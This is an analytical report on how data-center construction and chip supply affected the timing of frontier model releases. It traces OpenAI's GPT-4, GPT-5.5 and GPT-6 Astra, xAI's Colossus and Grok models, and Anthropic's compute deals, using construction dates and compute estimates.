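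OpenAI also considered waiting longer to release GPT-4. It worried that the launch would intensify competition between developers and lead them to neglect safety, so it asked expert forecasters how the timing might affect this risk. They predicted that another six months' delay would reduce it. OpenAI released the model in March, on the same day that Anthropic launched Claude.

People using the preview of Microsoft's new Bing search engine had been talking to a version of GPT-4 since February 7, five weeks before OpenAI launched the model. Microsoft did not confirm that Bing was using GPT-4 until launch day.

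Nothing in OpenAI's documents suggests that a lack of chips delayed GPT-4's release, but the shortage did limit access afterward. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained", so it capped how much paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model and put developers on a waitlist for the API, which lets other companies' software use the model. AIwire (2023) reported the same limits the day after the release. OpenAI said it would admit developers gradually to balance capacity with demand. It didn't open the GPT-4 API to all paying customers until July, almost four months after ChatGPT subscribers got access.

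The caps lasted even longer. In the OpenAI forum thread *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, an apparent staff member gives a limit of 40 messages every three hours and blames it mainly on "compute scarcity". The reply mentions custom versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023, so subscribers were still rationed at least eight months after the launch. More inference chips in March would have given more people access sooner, but they probably wouldn't have changed the release date, since OpenAI was willing to launch without them.

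### What each company gained

OpenAI got money and a machine designed around its own training runs. Much of the money was bound to return to Microsoft, because OpenAI had to buy its computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The investment therefore worked largely like cloud credit. *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*, a repost that quotes a New York Times interview, reports that in 2019 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected much of the money to come back.

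Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, and it built GPT-4 into Bing and its office and security software. OpenAI also agreed to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, 20% according to press reports. Less obviously, Microsoft gained engineering experience from building clusters for OpenAI, which let it offer the same kind of cluster to other customers. One of its vice presidents said this had become "the standard way we do it".

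The partnership left OpenAI dependent on Microsoft alone for its computing clusters. When the companies extended it in January 2023, OpenAI wrote that it trained all its models on Azure and that Azure would remain the exclusive provider for its research, API and products. If Microsoft had delivered the GPT-4 cluster six months late, OpenAI would have had no other supplier, and GPT-4 would probably have been delayed by about as long. When GPT-4 ran short of inference chips two months after the extension, OpenAI couldn't rent more from Amazon or Google. Exclusivity also helped OpenAI, because a cloud provider has more reason to risk money on an untested machine if the customer can't take its business elsewhere.

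Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive arrangement in January 2025, when OpenAI announced its Stargate data center project with other partners. Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity on new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go to a competitor if Microsoft declined to supply it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. By August 2026, OpenAI's compute partners besides Microsoft included Amazon's cloud service, CoreWeave, Oracle (which supplies the Abilene site) and SoftBank, according to *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, says that using a range of suppliers helps keep prices down and match each task to the best system. Having several suppliers also means that one late data center no longer has to delay everything OpenAI does.

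### The Fairwater sites

Microsoft kept building clusters for OpenAI after exclusivity ended. insideHPC's *Azure Unveils NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI* (2025) describes one with 4,608 Nvidia GB300 chips. GPT-4's cluster had more than five times as many chips, but each GB300 is about eight times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so the newer cluster has a higher peak speed.

Microsoft's largest projects are two sites called Fairwater, one in Atlanta and one in Wisconsin. According to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, each data center connects hundreds of thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips, and a network between the sites lets them work on the same training job. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said that training the latest models takes more than one or even two data centers.

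These sites needed new buildings. Atlanta took 30 months from land clearing to first operation in October 2025, while GPT-4's cluster in Iowa took about 12 months from the start of design to the first large run. The intervals start at different points, but comparing them gives some idea of how much time Microsoft saved in 2021 by having a building ready.

Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site roughly doubled from its opening size to 740,000 H100-equivalents by mid-June 2026. The Wisconsin site grew from no working capacity in January 2026 to about 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April. In June, Epoch projected that it would reach 890,000 in February 2027.

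Before Atlanta doubled, Lee calculated that it could complete about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time the original took. Lee expected Wisconsin to complete more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, but the site's expected completion has since slipped to 2028, so it will probably reach that rate later.

Epoch lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the users of both sites, but not what they run there. Neither company is known to have named a model trained at Fairwater. OpenAI released new models within months of Atlanta's opening, but it also had older Azure clusters and, by then, other suppliers. Without a statement from either company, there is no reliable way to calculate the lead time from Fairwater to a public model.

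## xAI's Colossus and the Grok models

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, turned an empty factory into a 100,000-chip cluster in about four months and released a competitive model less than six months later. Its second site has more than five times the computing capacity that the first had at that point, but Grok 5, the model xAI planned to train there, is at least eight months late. xAI ran the construction itself and owned the first site's chips, so the case gives an unusually clear view of how much fast building helps. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI.

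### How xAI built Colossus 1

xAI had trained its previous model, Grok 2, on about 24,000 H100 chips that it rented from Oracle. It then negotiated with Oracle over a far larger rental, reportedly worth $10 billion, but the talks ended in July 2024. Musk explained that xAI could catch up only by moving faster than every competitor, and so had to run the project itself. By then, work on its own site in Memphis, Tennessee, had already begun.

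xAI bought the chips outright. Fortune (2024) reported that some came out of the supply meant for Tesla, which Musk also runs, so xAI avoided part of the usual wait. The building was a vacant Electrolux appliance factory, and crews worked on it around the clock. Installing the chips took 19 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. CoreWeave's installations still took about three months the following spring.

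The grid couldn't supply the site that quickly. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, approved somewhat more than 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 139 megawatts in September 2024 and 278 megawatts the following February. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines brought in as temporary equipment. Satellite images from March 2025, when 200,000 chips were already running, showed that a second substation still wasn't quite connected. The turbine permit dates from July 2025, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, appealed against it. Much of the time xAI saved therefore came from running the chips before it had a full grid connection or the permit.

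### What the 122 days cover

On September 2, 2024, Musk wrote that xAI had brought the cluster online that weekend and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish", which puts the start at about the beginning of May. Epoch AI dates the first visible work, a new road on the site, to April 24, 131 days before Musk's post. Construction was well under way by June, so Fortune's report that xAI selected the site that month probably reflects when the choice became public.

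The 122 days include converting the factory, setting up temporary power and cooling, and installing and connecting the chips. They exclude constructing the building, finding the site, raising the money, ordering the chips and setting up the permanent power supply. The period also ended before any model was finished. Epoch AI estimates that only a quarter of the chips were working three weeks before the end, so most of the capacity was added in those last weeks.

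SpaceX's stock market filing, the *S-1/A*, compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. This comparison favors xAI because, as the filing mentions, xAI started with an existing factory shell. Microsoft's cluster for GPT-4 is a closer match because it also went into an existing building. That project took 12 months from the start of design to the first large run, so xAI was still fast by comparison.

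Sources also disagree on how long the expansion to 200,000 chips took. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* repeats the company's figure of roughly 92 days. Epoch AI doesn't count the expansion as working until February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000 chips. xAI may have started its count later, or stopped it when the chips were in place but not yet running.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

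The table lists the working capacity of both sites alongside the main Grok releases. The capacity figures cover all the chips at each site, including those SpaceXAI rents to others.

| Date | Colossus 1 (H100-equivalents) | Colossus 2 (H100-equivalents) | Grok release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2, 2024 | 100,000 | – | |
| Feb 17, 2025 | 200,000 | – | Grok 3 |
| Jul 2025 | 276,000 | – | Grok 4 (Jul 9) |
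| Oct 19, 2025 | 209,000 | 278,000 | |
| Apr 2026 | 276,000 | 556,000 | Grok 4.3 |
| Jun 15, 2026 | 276,000 | 1,112,000 | Grok 4.5 (early Jul) |

Musk had hoped to release Grok 3 by December 2024. In early January 2025 he wrote that its pre-training was complete, and xAI released it on February 17. The release came just under ten months after the first site work, while GPT-4 came out about 24 months after design of its cluster began. Epoch AI uses Grok 3's release day as the date the xAI cluster reached its full 200,000 chips, so xAI must have done most of the training on a smaller cluster.

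If pre-training took the four months from September to early January on Colossus's 100,000 chips, the same run would have taken about 17 months on the 24,000 chips that xAI had been renting. By this rough estimate, Colossus brought a model of that size forward by around a year. The saving would be smaller, and possibly zero, compared with a large Oracle cluster delivered on time, but xAI had no such cluster.

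Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At 35% utilization, 200,000 H100s would need:

**5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 7.1 million seconds, or 83 days**

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, 142 days after the cluster reached that size, so the run fits comfortably. Much of the pre-training may already have been done for Grok 3, because xAI presented Grok 4 mainly as a large increase in reinforcement learning. The 30,000 newer B200 chips that raised capacity to 276,000 H100-equivalents probably came too late to matter. Epoch AI dates them to July 22.

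Speed brought xAI close to the frontier for a time. SpaceX says that Grok reached frontier-level results on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert scientific knowledge, within two years of its first release, which was faster than other developers. SpaceX chose that benchmark, and it is only one measure, but xAI had started well behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and few new developers have caught up that quickly.

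### Colossus 2

xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, again next to an existing building. By September 8 it had connected a battery installation and put in enough chillers for about 200 megawatts, but the gas turbines across the border in Mississippi weren't fully hooked up. They appeared to be connected by October 19, when Epoch AI counts the first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors as working. Power seems to have been the last piece to fall into place.

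SpaceX claims that this first cluster took 91 days to build, less time than Colossus 1. By Epoch's dates, 233 days passed between the start of land clearing and first operation. If both are using the same end point, SpaceX started counting around July 20, almost five months after land clearing began.

In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, expected Colossus 2 to be fully training large models in early 2026. It noted that Nvidia had set aside the chips but xAI still had to raise the money for them. The forecast was reasonably accurate. A second cluster of about the same size was running by April 2026, and capacity had doubled again by mid-June. SpaceX's AI business spent $12.7 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

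SpaceX reports 1.0 gigawatt of compute power across the two sites at the end of March 2026, but it calculates this by multiplying the number of installed chips by their rated power draw, whether or not they are running. Epoch's estimates for early April add up to 830 megawatts of IT power. SpaceX also calls its system a "coherent" gigawatt-scale training cluster, meaning that the chips can work together on one job, but this was apparently difficult in practice. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays when it tried to link Colossus 1 with two campuses more than ten miles away.

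### Promised and actual dates for Grok 5

xAI originally planned to launch Grok 5 at the end of 2025, according to R&D World. In November 2025 Musk described it as a model with 6 trillion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4. The release date has moved several times:

| When the date was current | Expected release |
|---|---|
| During 2025 | End of 2025 |
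| Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| August 2026 | Before the end of 2026 |
| November 10, 2026 | Perhaps January or February 2027 |

The August date comes from CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, and is less certain than the others. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the first-quarter and November dates and confirms that Grok 5 was still unreleased on December 7.

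SpaceXAI kept releasing smaller models in the meantime. By early June 2026, it had finished training one with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the Grok model then in use, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). It was aiming for a mid-June release. Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reported the model's launch as Grok 4.5 on July 9, at least a month after training ended and about three weeks after the target date.

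Two more versions came out within the next eleven weeks, Grok 4.6 on August 12 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and Grok 4.7 on September 21 (Deutscher, 2026). Several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing in early December. The company can evidently release models often, but it has had much more trouble with the model that was supposed to justify the new site.

### Why Grok 5 is late

A shortage of chips may explain the first delay. *Musk Unveils Colossus 2, a Gigawatt-Scale xAI Supercomputer to Train Grok 5*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Musk had said Grok 5's training would start in September 2025. But Colossus 2 wasn't working until about mid-October. Epoch estimates that Colossus 1 also lost about a quarter of its capacity that autumn while xAI replaced air-cooled chillers with cooling towers.

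SpaceXAI hasn't published Grok 5's training compute. If both the parameters and the training data doubled from Grok 4, training would need about four times as much compute, or 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On the first Colossus 2 cluster, at 35% utilization, that would take 238 days with 16-bit arithmetic, so a run that started on October 19 would have ended in mid-June. With 8-bit arithmetic, it would take 119 days and end in mid-February. A first-quarter release was therefore barely possible, and only with 8-bit arithmetic and almost no time for post-training.

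By mid-June 2026, the whole site could have done the same run in about 60 days, even at 16-bit precision. If half the chips were busy with other work, a run started from scratch then would still have finished in mid-October. On these assumptions, a lack of compute has not been a good explanation for the delay for some time.

These assumptions could be wrong. Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. By the same method, the 10-trillion-parameter model would need about eleven times Grok 4's compute and would occupy the entire site for five and a half months. Parameter counts are also only a rough guide to compute, because the reported design uses only some of the parameters for each piece of text. SpaceX had compute to spare by then, or at least chose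 to sell it, since it rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. SpaceX wrote in its filing that May that Grok 5 was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The best-documented cause of delay is software. Musk has said that engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the company's training, reinforcement learning and inference software in C and C++. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he cited the rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer. The team had also made extensive changes to the example answers used in post-training, and new chips couldn't have replaced either the rewrite or these changes.

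The rewrite explains the timing of Grok 4.8 better than that of Grok 5. If it ended around November, when Musk discussed it, it began between March and May, too late to explain why Grok 5 missed its end-of-March deadline. It could easily have contributed to Grok 5's later delays, as could changes to the plan. In August, more than four months after the deadline, Musk said that SpaceX intended to include all the data from its 25 years of operation in Grok 5's training.

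Colossus 1's problems arose partly because xAI added chips as they became available, which left the site with three kinds (H100, H200 and B200). Constantin reports that this mixture and an aging network made the site hard to use for Grok, while the newer facilities have uniform Blackwell chips. Nobody has tied these problems to a particular release, but chips that are hard to use for training contribute less to the next model than one would expect from their number.

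Outages are a weaker explanation for Grok 5's timing. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) describes an outage in early September 2026 that disrupted several AI companies. It affected people using existing models, and Grok 4.7 still came out less than three weeks later. There is no good evidence that the outage delayed Grok 5.

SpaceXAI may also be waiting for a better model. On November 10, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 couldn't beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but thought that Grok 5 should. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that in August Musk told staff from Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, that xAI had "fallen behind". SpaceX had just bought Cursor for $60 billion, more than the roughly $49 billion that Epoch AI estimates both Colossus sites had cost by June.

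## Stargate Abilene, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at a data center in Abilene, Texas. Developers rarely say publicly where they trained a model. Satellite images and filings date the construction of each building at Abilene. The first building was working about 16 months after crews began clearing land, GPT-5.5 came out after 23 months, and Astra reached its first outside users after 27 months. The figure for GPT-5.5 needs care because the research firm SemiAnalysis disputes how much of its training took place in Abilene.

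### From cleared land to eight buildings

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the $500 billion infrastructure program that OpenAI announced in January 2025. Work on the site had begun more than seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that each of the eight buildings has 103 megawatts of IT power and about 127,000 H100-equivalents, and cost $3.9 billion.

| Event | Date | Months since land clearing | Working capacity (H100-equivalents) | Basis for the date |
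|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | May 31, 2024 | 0 | – | Satellite image |
| Building 1 works | Sep 26, 2025 | 16 | 127,000 | Estimate, close to a company announcement |
| Building 2 works | Dec 24, 2025 | 19 | 255,000 | Estimate from a state filing |
| GPT-5.5 release | Apr 23, 2026 | 23 | 255,000 | Exact |
| Buildings 3–4 work | May 23, 2026 | 24 | 509,000 | Estimate |
| Astra limited release | Sep 3, 2026 | 27 | 509,000 to 764,000 | Exact |
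| Buildings 5–6 work | by Sep 10, 2026 | 27 | 764,000 | Oracle statement, so a latest date |
| Buildings 7–8 work | Nov 1, 2026 | 29 | 1,019,000 | Estimate from the pace of Building 3 |

GPT-5.5 was released just under 7 months after the first building at Abilene began operating, and GPT-6 Astra about 11 months after. The two models were released about 4 and 8 months after the second building brought the site to roughly 100,000 chips.

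None of these figures measures the lead time from the decision to fund the project, because no company has published that date. Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI dates from the summer of 2025, when chips were already arriving in Abilene. The figures also leave out the time spent building some of the power supply. The 200-megawatt substation that serves the first two buildings dates from 2022, with an expansion in 2024, so the site already had much of the electricity it needed when crews began clearing land.

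Epoch's date for Building 1 has the best support. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch considered three months long enough to install 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A satellite image from late September shows cars parked in neat rows beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surround Building 2. Crusoe, the campus's developer, announced on September 30 that the first phase was live. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) describes a press tour on September 23 that passed through halls with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips.

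For Building 2, Epoch used the completion date in a Texas filing, and the building looked finished by mid-January. Buildings 3 and 4 required more guesswork. They looked complete on March 24, but few cars stood outside, and on April 22 Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational in Abilene, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch assumed Buildings 3 and 4 became operational a month after that post. For Buildings 5 and 6, Epoch used the date of an Oracle earnings call on which co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings. Those two buildings could have been working for several weeks by then.

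The date for the last two buildings is the least well supported. Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had in September 2025, so Epoch AI assumed it would need the same seven months to open. That calculation assumes Building 3 opened in April, but Epoch's own timeline gives May 23. If the May date is right, the wait is eight months and the campus was complete around November 18.

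### Crusoe, Oracle, OpenAI and Nvidia

At Abilene, four companies share the work that xAI did largely by itself at Colossus. Crusoe builds and operates the facility. Oracle owns the chips and rents them to OpenAI through its cloud service. Nvidia designs and supplies the chips. Its engineers also helped get them working together, in what the company calls a "joint bring-up" with OpenAI of the first cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips.

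This arrangement spares OpenAI a very large payment before it has any revenue from the chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on the September tour that chips are a huge share of capital expenditure, while customer revenue arrives over many months. He was explaining a separate deal from the day before, in which Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure and OpenAI would "pay as we go" for chips. That deal was a letter of intent and came too late to fund Building 1.

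The dates also depend on which company reports them. Crusoe announces when a phase is live, Oracle when it has delivered a building to its customer, and OpenAI when it has a model to release. Epoch assumes that "delivered" means the chips are installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns them. If Oracle used the word more loosely, Buildings 5 and 6 came into use later than the table shows.

### Training before the campus was complete

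OpenAI didn't need the whole campus to train a large model. The first two buildings could run from the older substation while crews were still installing chillers on the others. The one-gigawatt substation for the full site didn't look nearly complete until January 2026, and the on-site gas plant looked finished in March.

Epoch's figures imply that the first two buildings together can perform about 5.05 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. At 35% utilization, a 90-day run would use:

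**5.05 × 10²⁰ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP**

This is about 60 times the estimate for GPT-4, or about 30 times if the run used 16-bit arithmetic. It is a measure of the buildings' capacity, not an estimate of either model's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published.

A run of this size that started on December 24, 2025 would have ended on March 24, 2026. It would take only 23 days with all eight buildings, but a developer who waited for them couldn't have started until November 2026. Opening in phases therefore allowed such a run to finish about eight months earlier.

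### Where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on April 23, 2026, and made it available through the API a day later, after adding safeguards. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026), describes the model as "co-designed for, trained with, and served on" Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), published six days after the launch post, states that the model "was trained at our flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas", which runs GB200 systems on Oracle's cloud.

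SemiAnalysis had already objected to this kind of wording the day after the launch. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) wrote that Nvidia and OpenAI were using "precise language" and that the training on the 100,000-chip cluster was reinforcement learning only. They added that "it never achieved that scale."

The two accounts are compatible. Post-training is also training, so OpenAI's statement would be accurate even if it had done all the pre-training elsewhere. OpenAI does not say in either post that pre-training took place in Abilene. The mention of GB300 chips also suggests that some of the work, perhaps only serving users, happened at another site. Microsoft was running a GB300 cluster for OpenAI by October 2025, while the Abilene buildings in use before May 2026 seem to have had GB200s.

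The more specific claim, that OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's older Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100), is harder to trace. It appears in two newsletter digests, bayesiansapien's *GPT-5.5* (2026) and Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing*. Both summarize SemiAnalysis, so they count as one source at most. Kan and colleagues don't name the pre-training chips in their discussion of GPT-5.5. The detail may come from an emailed version of the article, or it may be an inference made in the digests.

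It is plausible, though. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, also for SemiAnalysis, that GB200 systems were unreliable. A developer planning a long pre-training run that autumn therefore had good reason to choose hardware it already knew. The remark about scale also has some support. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. GPT-5.5 must therefore have used about 100,000 at most.

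The construction dates don't rule out pre-training in Abilene, however. Building 1 alone could have completed a run of about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP between late September and Christmas, which is more than Epoch's estimate for all of Grok 4's training. SemiAnalysis didn't explain the basis for its claim, but it is probably right, since the claim was specific and OpenAI's later post could easily have contradicted it but didn't.

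If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI could have pre-trained GPT-5.5 without Abilene, and the 23 months from land clearing to release don't measure how long a lack of infrastructure delayed the model. The site could still have brought the release forward, because the newer chips are far better at generating text, which takes up much of reinforcement learning. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reports Nvidia's claim that they cut the cost per token (a short piece of text) of running models like GPT-5.5 by up to 35 times. Without Abilene, OpenAI would probably have had to do less reinforcement learning or take longer over it, but there isn't enough information to say how much longer.

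### When pre-training ended

OpenAI hasn't published a date for the end of GPT-5.5's pre-training. The date in circulation, March 24, 2026, is when The Information reported on an internal memo. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* summarizes that report. Altman had told employees that pre-training of a model codenamed Spud, which turned out to be GPT-5.5, was finished, and that the company expected to have a very strong model in "a few weeks". March 24 is therefore the latest plausible date for the end of pre-training, which could have come well before then.

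Pre-training of GPT-5.5 probably didn't end before December 2025. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), published under European disclosure rules, reports that the company collected web pages for training until approximately that month, and web pages are the usual material for pre-training. OpenAI collected some other data as late as February 2026, but that data may have gone into post-training, as may the examples that OpenAI generated with GPT-5.4. The summary also states that GPT-5.5 isn't a modification of an earlier model, which confirms that OpenAI trained a new base model for it.

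Pre-training therefore ended between about December 2025 and March 24, 2026. Early March or before seems more likely than the last few days of that period, because outsiders were using a finished-looking model soon after March 24. SemiAnalysis had been testing GPT-5.5 for "the past few weeks" by April 24, some Nvidia employees had tried it for several weeks, and OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the release. If pre-training had ended just before the memo became public, OpenAI would have had perhaps two weeks to turn the base model into something these testers could use.

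In mid-March, Altman also said at an infrastructure conference that OpenAI was "training right now" in Abilene what he hoped would be the best model in the world. *GPT 6*, a web page that tracks news about OpenAI's models, interprets this as a reference to GPT-6. GPT-5.5 fits at least as well, given OpenAI's later statement about where it trained that model. If pre-training was over by then, Altman was describing reinforcement learning, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's account.

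On these dates, GPT-5.5 came out between one month and almost five months after pre-training ended. GPT-4 took six and a half to seven and a half months from a similar starting point. GPT-5.5's release lag, counted from the end of all training, was even shorter, but OpenAI hasn't said when post-training ended.

Chips were scarce during this period even though two Abilene buildings were operating. OpenAI decided to shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free computing capacity for Spud. There is no evidence that the shortage delayed GPT-5.5.

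### Astra's training run

GPT-6 Astra followed 133 days after GPT-5.5, and OpenAI described its training more explicitly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that the company trained the model in its largest run yet, using more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number.

On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 had solved 35%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the new model. The bigger run does not account for all of this improvement. OpenAI credits "advances across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*), and for the first time, the company used other models to help supervise training.

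Brockman declined to discuss Astra's internal details when asked whether it was a new pre-train. The mention of pre-training advances and the fast fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss during 2026 both suggest that it was. But the run on more than 100,000 GPUs could have been pre-training, reinforcement learning or both.

OpenAI also hasn't said when the run began. The first two buildings hold about 100,000 chips by Epoch's estimate, so the run either used nearly all of both or extended into Buildings 3 and 4, which opened around late May. Astra's limited release came 103 days after that opening, and OpenAI also had to complete post-training and some extra safety testing that slowed the release. That would leave little time for a run that started from scratch in late May. It seems more likely that OpenAI began in the first two buildings, perhaps as soon as they were no longer needed for GPT-5.5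 in April, and added chips later if necessary.

If so, Abilene's construction schedule did limit Astra. The site couldn't support a run on 100,000 chips until Building 2 opened at the end of 2025, and GPT-5.5 then had priority on some of those chips. The other six buildings probably mattered less to Astra's training, though Buildings 3 and 4 could have taken over other work.

On September 3, OpenAI released Astra only to organizations in its Daybreak Access program, and promised access for paying ChatGPT users and API customers "in the coming days". The 27-month figure therefore covers the time from land clearing to limited release, and general release came slightly later.

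Huang also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Eight buildings with 50,000 chips each would hold 400,000, so Huang may have meant the finished Abilene campus.

### Promises and delays at the other Stargate sites

Stargate's public targets mostly concern capacity that OpenAI has secured, which can mean a contract for a building that doesn't exist yet. In January 2025, OpenAI committed to securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. In late April 2026, it announced that it had passed this goal. A week earlier, Oracle had reported that 200 megawatts were operational in Abilene, or 2% of the target.

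| Promise | Made | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW secured by 2029 | Jan 2025 | Passed by Apr 2026 |
| 10 GW secured by the end of 2025 | Sep 2025 | Probably missed by up to four months |
| Sites totaling nearly 7 GW within three years | Sep 2025 | Five sites due in late 2028 |
| Some Oracle sites finished in 2027 | Not public | Reportedly moved to 2028; Oracle denies a delay |

The second target, which OpenAI and its partners announced on the Abilene press tour, was a more ambitious version of the first. OpenAI hasn't said exactly when it passed 10 gigawatts, but it wrote on April 29 that it had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. The total was therefore still below 10 gigawatts at the end of January, unless it had reached 13 by April 29, which OpenAI would surely have mentioned.

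Five new sites announced on the same tour were to bring the total to nearly 7 gigawatts within three years, by about September 2028. Five of the seven American sites are due in late 2028, so the group is roughly on time or a few months late. Goldman also reported a 600-megawatt expansion near the Abilene campus. Epoch's projection for the campus excludes this expansion and stops at the 824 megawatts of IT power in the existing eight buildings.

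Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the work, says that Oracle moved the completion of some OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labor and materials. It doesn't name the sites. Oracle denied that any site it needed to meet its contract was late and said it had agreed on the timelines with OpenAI. Both accounts could be right if Oracle had privately planned to finish earlier than its contract required.

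The length of the reported delay is also unclear, since a move from 2027 to 2028 could mean a few weeks or well over a year. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages* suggests a year or more. Money may also have been a problem. Fortune (2025) reported that investors worried about how Oracle would pay for the construction after its cloud revenue fell short of expectations, although nobody has linked this to a particular site's schedule.

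SoftBank, the Japanese investment company developing the sites in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, promised "fast-build" facilities there, but Milam County has one of the longest schedules of the seven sites. None of these delays could have affected GPT-5.5 or Astra, because even the original completion dates were after both releases.

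## Anthropic's suppliers, financing and shortage of capacity

Anthropic ran short of compute in the first half of 2026 even though it had signed some of the largest supply agreements in the industry. Most of the capacity it had ordered was still under construction. In May it filled part of the gap by renting a finished data center, Colossus 1, from SpaceX. Lenders had meanwhile committed nearly $50 billion to chips and buildings for Anthropic, so the case helps distinguish a shortage of money from a shortage of working hardware.

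### What Anthropic ordered

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists the company's main compute deals as of May 2026. The table adds dates and first capacity from other announcements and from Epoch AI's site records.

| Supplier | Announced | Size | Chips | First capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack | Nov 2025 | $50 billion, with 1.43 GW of IT power at five sites | Google TPUs | Probably 2026 |
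| Microsoft and Nvidia | Nov 18, 2025 | $30 billion of Azure services | Nvidia GPUs | Unclear |
| Google and Broadcom | Apr 6, 2026 | 5 GW | Next-generation Google TPUs | From 2027 |
| Amazon | Apr 20, 2026 | Up to 5 GW | Amazon Trainium2 and Trainium3 | First half of 2026 (Jun 2025 under earlier deals) |
| SpaceX | May 6, 2026 | Over 300 MW at first | Over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs | Within a month |

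The two April agreements cover up to 10 gigawatts of capacity, but Anthropic expected to have less than one gigawatt of that by the end of 2026. Anthropic has worked closely with Amazon since 2023, and their April agreement extended that partnership (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon says Anthropic's commitment under the agreement is more than $100 billion over ten years.

Anthropic (2026) first described the Google and Broadcom agreement as "multiple gigawatts" of capacity, and gave the figure of 5 gigawatts a month later. About 3.5 gigawatts will come through Broadcom, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Broadcom told regulators that Anthropic's use of this capacity depends on its "continued commercial success", so the agreement isn't a fixed order.

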